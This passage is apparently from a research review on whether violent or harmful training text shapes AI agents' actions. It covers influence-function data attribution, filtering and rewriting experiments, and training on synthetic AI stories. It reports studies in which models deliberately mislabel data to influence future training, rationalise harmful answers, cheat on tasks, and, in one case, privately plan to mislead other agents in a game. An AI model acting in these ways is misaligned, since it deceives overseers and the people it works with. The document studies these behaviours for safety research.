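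A model's words can also be actions, depending on what happens to them next. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label records of an AI that had disobeyed an operator on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when it had read that the correct label would train future models not to refuse. When the instructions said the correct label would have the opposite effect, the rate fell to 17%. The label was a single word, but it was also an attempt to influence how other models would be trained.

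Khursheed and colleagues came closest to changing a model's professed values and then checking its conduct. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow three versions of a short constitution, all of which told it to avoid harm. The trained models picked the cheeses and companies that the constitution favoured, and answered fewer harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. But in the agentic misalignment tests, two of them took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often.

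The researchers then rewarded the models for answering the disguised requests. The models learned to comply, and before 92% of their harmful answers they argued that their rules didn't apply. In one case, the argument was that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. Teaching the models principles had led them to write more about those principles, including excuses for breaking them.

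### Toxic posts on a network of agents

Violent words may also spread from one agent to another. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, studied about 75,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network on which only AI agents post. They scored posts and comments for toxicity with an automated classifier and counted the top 10% as toxic. Agents that had encountered more toxic posts were more likely to have written a toxic comment. A program given only the number of toxic posts an agent had encountered could predict with 87% accuracy whether the agent had ever written a toxic comment. Guessing yes for every agent would have been 61% accurate.

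Some of this pattern would appear even if agents had no influence on one another. Coppolillo and colleagues could not see what the agents read, so they counted a post as read only if the agent had commented on it. An agent counted as having read 50 posts had therefore written at least 50 comments. If each comment had an independent 5% chance of being toxic, 40% of agents would have written a toxic one after ten comments and 92% after 50.

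Toxic posts were more strongly associated with toxic comments than other posts were, and the number of comments can't explain the difference. But agents with rude personalities may be more likely to join rude threads, which could explain it. Creators give the agents their personalities, and about a third of the agents whose descriptions the researchers checked had instructions that invited toxic content. Sexual content accounted for 61% of those instructions and violence for about 2%, so the study provides little evidence about threats.

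Even if toxic posts do make agents write toxic comments, the effect comes from exposure during use, not from training. A post that an agent answers becomes part of its prompt and can influence the reply without changing the model. The post's direct influence ends when it is no longer in the prompt. Pretraining on the same post would slightly change the model's parameters, which could affect conversations where the post never appears.

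The Chirper.ai agents also had little to do except write. An agent that picks up violent exaggeration from an office chat might talk about burning down the building and still book the meeting room correctly. Researchers would have to observe how it uses the booking system to learn whether the chat affects more than the agent's language.

### What a test of carry-over has to measure

With one model trained on violent exaggeration and a twin trained without it, researchers would put both in the same situations and compare

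P(violent act | trained with exaggeration) − P(violent act | trained without it)

Researchers should measure violent language separately from violent acts. Suppose that training on exaggeration raises the share of runs with violent talk from 5% to 30%, while violent acts stay at 2%. In that case, the model has learned only a way of speaking. If violent acts instead double to 4% while violent talk stays at 5%, the training has carried over into the model's actions, and a search for violent language would miss it.

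The acts have to be moves or tool calls that change the environment, and researchers should record each attempt before any safeguard blocks it. Every situation should offer a peaceful way to achieve the goal, or the task alone may explain the violence. Researchers would also need to count how often each model acts at all, since a model that rarely uses its tools, as Command R did, can look safe for that reason. Both models should get the same prompts, without forum language at least at first, so that the effect of training isn't confused with the effect of seeing that language in the prompt.

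If the model trained on exaggeration attacks more often, researchers should ask it about the scenario to help explain the difference. They should check whether it also mistakes more jokes for threats and whether it believes the people in the scenario are real. Its answers might not match its behaviour, so researchers should also test, for example, whether it still attacks when the scenario makes clear that the threat was a joke.

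Such a test would also need many more runs than most of these studies used. If a model does nothing violent in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% with 80% probability would take roughly 1,100 runs per model.

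## Whether a violent choice can be traced to training text

Training a second version of a large model to see whether it attacks less often is expensive. Training data attribution is a cheaper alternative that uses one finished model to estimate which training examples made a given output more or less likely. If it worked well, researchers could take a model that had ordered a nuclear strike, list the documents that made the order more likely, and see whether they were deterrence theory, game logs or joking threats about everyday things such as parking.

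No published study seems to have traced an agent's violent choice to training text. Researchers have tested such tracing on grammar, facts, refusals, bad advice and a planted nonsense word, with mixed results.

### The effect of one document

A model learns from a vast number of documents, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused a violent choice. Attribution methods usually estimate only how the choice would change if one document counted slightly more in training.

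Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let L(z, θ) be the model's loss on document z. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over all n documents. Now give one document z a little extra weight, ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

An ε of 1/n counts the document twice, and an ε of −1/n removes it. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

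(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the remaining steps. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a table that records how fast each slope of the average loss changes as each parameter moves. For any quantity f that depends smoothly on the parameters, the chain rule then gives the influence function:

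I(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z, θ) is the direction that makes the document less likely, and the minus sign reverses it. H⁻¹ adjusts for how freely the parameters can move, since one more document hardly shifts a parameter that the rest of the corpus tightly constrains. ∇f(θ)ᵀ converts the shift in the parameters into a change in f. A positive result means that extra weight on the document would raise f, although some papers use the opposite sign.

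For a violent choice, f could compare two moves in the same crisis:

f(θ) = log P(strike | briefing) − log P(talks | briefing)

Some documents simply teach a model to answer a briefing with a move from the list, which makes both a strike and talks more likely. Subtracting the second term cancels much of that shared effect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of contrast between correct and incorrect sentences. For two of the four grammatical patterns they studied, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant training text.

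### A two-parameter example

Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b. Its average loss is lowest at the trained values, a = b = 0, and near them it equals 2a² + ½b² plus a constant. Let f = a + b − 3 be the log-odds that the model chooses a strike over talks. At the trained values f is −3, so the model is e⁻³, or about 0.05, times as likely to choose a strike as talks.

The corpus contains a general's memoir that defends a first strike, and a rant that says "nuke them all" about parking. Near the trained values, and leaving out constants, the loss on the memoir is −2a and the loss on the rant is −b. The pieces of the formula are

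∇f = (1, 1), H = [4 0; 0 1], H⁻¹ = [¼ 0; 0 1]

∇L(memoir) = (−2, 0), ∇L(rant) = (0, −1)

and the two influences are

I(memoir) = −(1 × ¼ × (−2) + 1 × 1 × 0) = 0.5

I(rant) = −(1 × ¼ × 0 + 1 × 1 × (−1)) = 1

A direct calculation confirms the second figure. With extra weight ε on the rant, training sets b to the value that minimises ½b² − εb, which is ε, so f rises by ε.

The memoir has a larger gradient than the rant but only half the influence, because the rest of the corpus constrains parameter *a* much more tightly than parameter *b*. Without the Hessian, the memoir would score 2 and the rant 1, which is the wrong order. These numbers are invented and are not evidence about real memoirs or rants.

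If the corpus has 1,000 documents, counting the rant twice raises f by 0.001, which makes a strike about 0.1% more likely relative to talks. In a real corpus, one document would usually have a far smaller effect, so researchers rank documents by influence and remove or change a large group of them.

### Why the Hessian has to be approximated

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 98 million terabytes, and inverting the matrix would be even harder.

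The crudest shortcut ignores the Hessian, H, and compares the gradients directly. A better one, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and approximates its part of H using two much smaller tables. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the two tables have 32 million entries in total, instead of 256 trillion. EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC.

Grosse and colleagues first applied EK-FAC influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They studied pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned, and their results concern how a model became able to produce a response. They therefore could not determine why a fine-tuned assistant chose that response over another, and the same difficulty would arise in explaining why an agent chose to attack.

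The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that real networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. The derivation therefore can't guarantee that the scores are right, so researchers have to check them by retraining models.

### A test with known answers

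*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common checks of attribution methods. The first tests whether a method's scores predict what models do after retraining on random parts of the data. The second tests whether the method ranks highly the examples that researchers already know are relevant.

Sindlinger and colleagues combined retraining with the second check. They removed the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one small model on the full corpus and another on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences had evidently made a difference on those questions, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

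With the largest training corpus, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right pattern in tests of sentences such as "There are few cars". The best figure was 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

In the results for facts, 22% of the highest-ranked sentences from Wikipedia were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame a common adjustment that puts all gradients on the same scale, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A violent exaggeration such as "Nuke them all" is also very short, so it could rank highly for the same reason.

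### Word matching, similarity search and probes

Methods that need less computation look for documents that resemble the output. BM25, a standard search formula, scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. A search for "nuclear strike" would return both a rant about parking that uses those words and a textbook on deterrence. It would miss a post by a commuter who wants the designer of a ticket machine at the bottom of the sea, because the post doesn't contain either word.

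Similarity search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text. It could match "launch the missiles" with "wipe them off the map" even though the two phrases share only the word "the". But it doesn't measure what the model under study learned from either text.

A probe does use that model's activations. It scores each document z by v · a(z), where v is the direction for a concept such as violence and a(z) is the model's average activation on the document. Vetter and colleagues ranked web pages in much the same way.

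Training data attribution methods often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on 35 fine-tuned models, using 1,000 documents for each. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings or shared words. The paper tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. BM25, which scores documents by shared words, often responded to repeated wording in prompt templates.

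Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to check which rankings were right. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company might find a method to support either blaming forum users for its agent's violence or clearing them.

### Tracing a concept instead of one answer

An influence function can also respond to incidental parts of an output. Kowal and colleagues studied a model that, when asked about revenge, recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

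Concept Influence, their alternative, replaces f with the strength of a concept in the model's activations:

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here x is a test prompt and its answer, and v is the direction for a trait such as "evil". For the same answer about revenge, this method identified examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues also showed that two faster methods are rough approximations of Concept Influence. Both ignore the Hessian and how parameter changes spread through the network. The table gives the time for 1,000 training examples, excluding the time to prepare the Hessian.

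| Method | What it compares | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradient of an answer and gradient of the example | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Gradient of a concept and gradient of the example | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | Concept direction and the gap between the example's answer and the model's own | 142 s |
| Vector filter | Concept direction and the example's activations | 57 s |

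To test the rankings, the researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They then removed the highest-ranked examples and trained again. In every case this lowered the model's "evil" score, which another model assigned to its answers. Concept Influence did best with Qwen2.5 7B. Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could make a model worse than training on the whole dataset.

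The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, presumably because it searched for evil text and wrong sums don't look evil. Those sums still helped to make the model worse. A probe for violence would rank violent exaggeration highly because it looks violent, whether or not it affects what an agent does.

### Removing the most influential bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether all harmful examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions. They weighted the answers' gradients using another model's ratings of the answers, so that f contrasted bad answers with good ones. The same approach could work for an agent, using escalation scores from ten runs of a crisis instead of the ratings.

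They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each condition, with different starting values and data orders.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% most influential | about 40% |
| 20% least influential | almost 55% |
| 20% least harmful, according to a safety classifier | about 47% |

The ranking was clearly informative, since removing equal numbers of examples had opposite effects depending on their rank. But removing the most influential fifth left about eight-ninths of the misalignment, and training on the least influential examples alone still misaligned the model.

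Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those traits worked less well than selecting them by influence. The rankings also varied between models. On the career and education data, scores from two models were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas scores from two training runs of the same model usually correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A list of the rants that most affected one agent might therefore be a poor predictor of which rants most affected another.

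### When removal hardly helps

Some behaviours barely change when researchers remove the training examples that seem responsible. In the 2026 forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied habits that OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning on about 25,000 examples. One habit was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained such a phrase, yet removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible did not make the model say it less.

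Rosser and Lee tried influence functions, probes, other activation-based methods and a language model as judge. For most of the seven behaviours, none of these did better than removing examples at random, with refusal the main exception. Training on coding problems alone also produced several of the behaviours, including a liberal lean. They suspect that earlier training had already formed assistant characters with these habits, and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out.

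If violent exaggeration works similarly, an agent's violent tendencies could come from a character formed by a very large number of posts. Each post might then have too little effect to stand out in a ranking of training texts by influence.

The methods did better when the researchers knew the source of the problem. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed half the mixture.

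| Method for choosing what to remove | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 18.72% |
| Random | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 12.15% |
| Activation-based method | 6.14% |
| Probe | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 0.00% |

The apparent conflict with the study of career advice, where influence scores beat a safety classifier, comes from a difference in the data. All the career advice was bad, so a classifier had little to separate. Here half the data was harmless, and the judge could pick out the bad half. In a web corpus, a judge could probably find much of the violent exaggeration in the same way, but it couldn't tell which examples, if any, make an agent more violent.

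Deletion may also be a poor way to use influence scores. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by how much they seemed to support refusing harmful requests. OLMo2 7B scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher is better. Deleting the top examples lowered the score to 0.825, and deleting random ones lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the answers in the top examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. The ranking was therefore useful for finding examples that could do a lot of harm if rewritten, even though deleting them made little difference.

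Long documents add another problem. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small pretrained model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but noticeably damaged the model's general use of language. Coalson and colleagues then identified about 2% of the tokens and discouraged the model from learning them, which cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

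The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. The same could happen with the post by the recipe blogger who wants to murder her blender. One sentence is a violent joke and the rest is about soup, so a single score for the whole post would be a poor measure of the joke's effect.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

An agent's violent choice might also come from the rewards it received in later training. In reinforcement learning, the training examples are rollouts, the model's own attempts at a task. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution can identify the rollouts from which a model learned a behaviour.

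Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". Ten written examples introduced the link, and some rollouts that contained the word then earned a bonus. In an earlier, closely matched setup, Nautiyal had removed the rewarded rollouts and retrained the model, which lowered the share of test prompts on which it produced the word by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing, so the rewarded rollouts were known to be the cause.

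Gradient-based methods found the rewarded rollouts at more than four times the rate expected by chance. A ranking by gradient size alone did too, although it contained no information about the nonsense word. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns only when their rewards differ. The bonus created these differences, so large gradients mostly indicated when the model had learned something. Within the period when the bonus applied, every method performed close to chance.

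Scores for individual rollouts were unstable. After a correction for fluency, one model's result was 0.624 with one set of answers and 0.526 with another (0.5 is chance). A gradient for the nonsense word itself gave a more consistent signal across all three training runs, which again suggests that short passages may be easier to trace than whole texts.

An agent trained to win crisis games would pose the same problem. A rollout with a nuclear strike might have a large gradient only because the strike won and the other attempts lost. If the rewards for winning produced the agent's violent habit, searching its pretraining text would not find the cause.

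### Twenty exaggerations in a thousand documents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that violent exaggeration makes up 0.5% of a corpus and 2% of the 1,000 documents with the most influence on the choice between a strike and talks. A random selection would contain about five such documents, and this one contains 20. Violent exaggeration is therefore enriched fourfold:

2% / 0.5% = 4

Luck is a poor explanation. If someone drew 1,000 documents at random, 20 or more would contain violent exaggeration only about once in three million tries. But the exaggeration might be there because of something else about the documents, such as their informal style:

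| | Whole corpus | 1,000 most influential |
|---|---|---|
| Casual forum posts | 10% | 40% |
| Share of those posts with violent exaggeration | 5% | 5% |
| Violent exaggeration overall | 0.5% | 2% |

In this case, casual forum posts as a whole are four times as common among the highly ranked texts as in the training data, but the share of those posts that contain violent exaggeration is no higher. The posts might rank highly because they are short or because they contain arguments. A fair comparison would match each violent joke with a harmless post of similar length from the same forum.

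If the 1,000 documents at the other end of the ranking, which most strongly favour talks, also include 20 violent exaggerations, then such posts push the model in both directions. The register view predicts this, since the model could learn restraint from a thread in which people laugh at a threat.

Even a one-sided result would cover only a tiny part of the corpus. In a corpus of a billion documents, five million would contain violent exaggeration, and the list shows 20 of them. Small effects from the rest could add up to more than the effects of those 20, or cancel them out. As Matlin and colleagues point out, the sum of document scores is not the effect of changing the whole group, so adding up all the scores wouldn't show which happens.

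Researchers could test the cause directly by comparing a model with an otherwise identical one trained without violent exaggeration. They would also need a third model, trained without an equal number of matched harmless posts, and should train several models of each kind. The figures below are invented rates of violent moves.

| Full corpus | Without exaggeration | Without matched posts | Likely explanation |
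|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 4% | The exaggeration increased violence |
| 4% | 2% | 2% | Forum posts of this kind increased violence |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | Removing either made no difference |

The last result could mean either that the influence scores were wrong or that other documents taught the model the same thing. Similarly, when Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported particular facts, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. If other text can have the same effect as the exaggeration, filtering out the exaggeration won't make the agent safer, even if the exaggeration would have had an effect on its own.

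Such tests require a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours for the retraining that checked its attributions. Researchers could start with small models and measure only f, the relative probability of a strike and talks. But such models might be unable to play a wargame, so researchers would have to repeat the test on a larger one to learn whether the exaggeration affects what an agent does.

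## What happens when the training text is changed

The strongest test of whether a kind of text matters is to train two models on data that differs only in that text, keeping their design, post-training and tests the same. Any difference in their behaviour must then come from the text or from chance variation between training runs.

Changing a corpus usually changes more than one thing. Other pages have to replace those removed, and added documents differ from the rest of the corpus in subject, style and length as well as in what a model learns from them. A good experiment also needs a comparison that accounts for these side effects.

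### Four corpora with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. One model got the text unchanged. For a second, they used a list of keywords to remove pages about AI, including any that mentioned HAL 9000 or OpenAI, which cut about 9% of the text. Two more models got the full text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI behaving badly when the stakes are high, and the other's showed it behaving well.

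The test consisted of 4,174 written scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues had generated synthetic documents about similar situations for the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not for the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table shows how often models chose the bad option. The last column is for models that had been post-trained and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

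| Pretraining text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Pages about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Pages removed and good AI added | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Random guessing would pick the good option 50% of the time, so the ordinary base model only slightly preferred it. Removing pages about AI made the model pick it more often, which suggests that what people write about AI had made its choices somewhat worse. But the keyword list also matched neutral pages about machine learning, so the result doesn't show which pages caused the change.

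The model trained with added stories of bad AI was the worst of the base models, yet after post-training it did better than the ordinary model. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only in the last 1% of base training, the effect was much larger and it lasted. The rate of bad behaviour rose to 74% before post-training and was still 43% afterwards. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

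If that is right, timing could matter for violent exaggeration, which is spread throughout an ordinary corpus. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture, and they can't explain why the model trained on bad stories from start to finish improved partway through.

### Why good examples did more than filtering

Many of the added documents about good AI describe an AI that considers the harmful option, rejects it and explains why. The training text without pages about AI had almost no examples of an AI facing such a decision, since filtering can remove bad examples without adding better ones.

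The good documents also closely resembled the test, with about 2,800 of them for each article question. The model improved on the textbook questions too, so it hadn't just memorised answers, but those questions were still about the same kinds of risk. Adding fiction worked much less well. One collection consisted of out-of-copyright books rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. Tice and colleagues suspect that too much of this text was plot and scenery, or that small models can't apply lessons from such stories to questions about deceiving their developers. Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs did reduce misbehaviour, so fiction can work under some conditions.

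The equivalent for violent exaggeration would be to add text in which someone furious thinks about violence and then deals with the problem peacefully. On this evidence, that might work better than deleting rants, though nobody seems to have tried it.

The benefit survived further training on about 730 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, but it did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none did consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, even the model trained with good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

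One explanation, from the character view, is that the added documents made a good assistant the most likely character, but the model had still learned the others, and bad advice could bring them out. Text aimed at a particular association may work better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues with documents that broke the link between cheating on a task and being a bad character in general. This eliminated the emergent misalignment that learning to cheat had otherwise caused.

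The main results of Tice and colleagues come from models choosing between written options, and the emergent misalignment test also used written answers. Their models were too weak to work as agents with tools.

### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

GPT-4chan was an early demonstration of training on toxic text. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, and had bots post the model's output there. The model wrote fluently in the board's offensive style. But Kilcher had no matched model for comparison, and GPT-4chan could only write posts, so the stunt provides little evidence about whether the effects of such training carry over into other actions.

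In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus different amounts of 4chan text, from none to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture and scored the models' writing for toxicity from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

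| What the researchers did after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the base model more toxic, as expected for words under the inheritance view, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. This advantage was small with ordinary fine-tuning and large with steering. It was greatest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan. Above that share, toxicity after steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the model trained on C4 alone.

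Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure how entangled a concept *i* is by its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose someone steers the model by subtracting 5 units of the toxicity direction from its activations. If a harmless concept's direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the toxicity direction, that concept changes by 5 × 0.8 = 4 units. If the overlap is 0.2, it changes by only 1 unit, so the steering damages it much less.

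Li and colleagues tested whether more data reduces the overlap by training tiny models that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare, their directions overlapped heavily with those of other patterns, but the overlap fell sharply as examples became more common. In the larger models, training on 4chan text also improved simple classifiers that detected toxicity from the activations, but only by about one percentage point on average.

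Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between the weakly steered 4chan model and the strongly steered clean model. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model was less toxic and better at predicting text. But on a second set of prompts, the clean model was less toxic, scoring 13.3 against the 4chan model's 20.1.

These results partly support the register view, because a model needs examples of a way of speaking to represent it well. But a model that recognises toxicity may not recognise exaggeration. The 4chan text contains sincere hatred, threats and jokes, and the experiment didn't separate them. It also measured only what the models wrote.

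### Rewriting harmful pages

Filtering can make a model less safe. In the safety pretraining experiments by Maini and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained only on the safest web pages complied with harmful requests more often than one trained on ordinary pages.

After safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. They differed only after Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The ordinary model then began to comply again. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training. From the third row on, each model also includes the additions in the rows above.

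| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Harmful pages rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| Dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons based on harmful pages | 20.0% |
| Warning tags in unsafe passages | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues explain the second row by saying that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rewritten pages keep the subject but change how the text treats it, so they come closer to testing register than a filter does. But they also add explanations of why something is harmful, so the improvement could come from the calmer register, the explanations or both.

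The warning tags were special tokens that the researchers scattered through unsafe passages. When the trained model wrote an answer, their software discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to a tag. Adding tags only in fine-tuning worked much less well, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training. All these figures are for written answers.

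### Labels and instructions that explain bad text

Even if a special tag can mark text as unsafe, a sentence saying "this is a joke" may not be enough to mark it as unserious. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents that made false claims, with notices before and after the text saying that the content was fictional. When questioned later, the model identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

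The model could learn the distinction. Penman built an add-on that alters the gradients during fine-tuning, and with it the model called the claims fictional about 91% of the time, even though the documents no longer had notices. Ordinary training had taught the model what the documents said, but mostly not that they were labeled fictional.

This is a problem for the register view. A model may understand a joke in its prompt but fail to learn from a training document that the content was a joke. Real exaggeration may be easier to learn from because its wording and the replies to it also show that it isn't literal, whereas everything between the notices in Penman's documents treated the false claim as true. The study also measured only the model's stated beliefs.

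An instruction that asks for bad behaviour can work better than a label. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* with replies from Change My View, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. They fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and toxic. In some versions, the training prompt also asked for a mean or harassing reply, but the test prompt did not.

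Four of the five instructions lowered the harassment scores of the model's later replies, compared with those of a model trained with ordinary prompts and told to behave well during the test. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than the milder "Write a harassing response". Asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system didn't work, and irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" didn't work as well. The replies also became slightly more persuasive, perhaps because the model that judged them gave polite replies higher scores.

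A simple calculation suggests why this helps. Suppose a model chooses between a mean reply and a polite one, and gives the mean reply a probability p. Training on a mean reply raises its score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.95 if p is 0.05 under an ordinary prompt, but only 0.2 if an instruction to be mean has already raised p to 0.8. The smaller increase should mean less change in how the model behaves without the instruction.

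This can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment by Wichers and colleagues, the instructions didn't make the untrained model cheat on programming tasks, but some of them reduced the cheating it learned.

Web pages rarely come with an instruction like "Write a furious post that you don't mean." The surrounding text might serve the same purpose if, for example, the forum is called "Rants" or everyone in the thread is competing to sound angriest. But the Reddit experiment involved fine-tuning on replies and measured harassment in words. It didn't test pretraining, jokes or an agent's actions.

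### Documents about what people want

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) came closest to the missing experiment. They changed what documents say about people and then measured what agents do. They started with 1,625 descriptions of how people use AI assistants and generated four matched versions of each, which differed in people's main motive. In one version, a researcher uses an AI to review the literature so that others can understand it. In another, the researcher uses the AI to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders. The other two versions describe people who want to advance their careers honestly or just finish the task.

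Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on each set of documents three times, then had the models play a trust game. A player starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another person. The amount sent triples, and the other person may return some of it. When the other person had a record of ten exploitative exchanges, models trained on documents about helpful people still sent $4.30 on average, while models trained on documents about exploitative people sent $0.08. These models sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, so the documents had made them distrust people in particular.

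In a second game, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double each month, up to that limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month forever. Four agents running the original model took 10 tons each. A fifth, trained on documents about exploitative people, took 23.3 tons on average in the first month. That left 36.7 tons, which grew to only 73.4. None of the 15 groups with such an agent sustained the fishery for 12 months, compared with 14 of 15 groups whose fifth agent was trained on documents about helpful people. In every run, the exploitative agent privately planned to mislead the others.

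These actions are simulated, but they have consequences within the game, and they come from a model trained on documents that mostly describe human motives. When Kumar and colleagues trained on another set of documents that avoided describing how AI assistants behave, the lake still collapsed every time. Documents about misaligned AI from Tice and colleagues had a weaker effect, and 5 of 15 groups lasted the year. Models trained on unhappy text about misfortunes that were nobody's fault did not develop the same distrust of users, although Kumar and colleagues couldn't get usable results from them in the fishing game.

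When all five agents had been fine-tuned on documents about helpful people, only 6 of 15 groups lasted 12 months, whereas all five groups running the original model did, so fine-tuning can damage cooperation even when the documents describe kindness. With no record of the other player, models trained on either set of documents sent more money than the original model.

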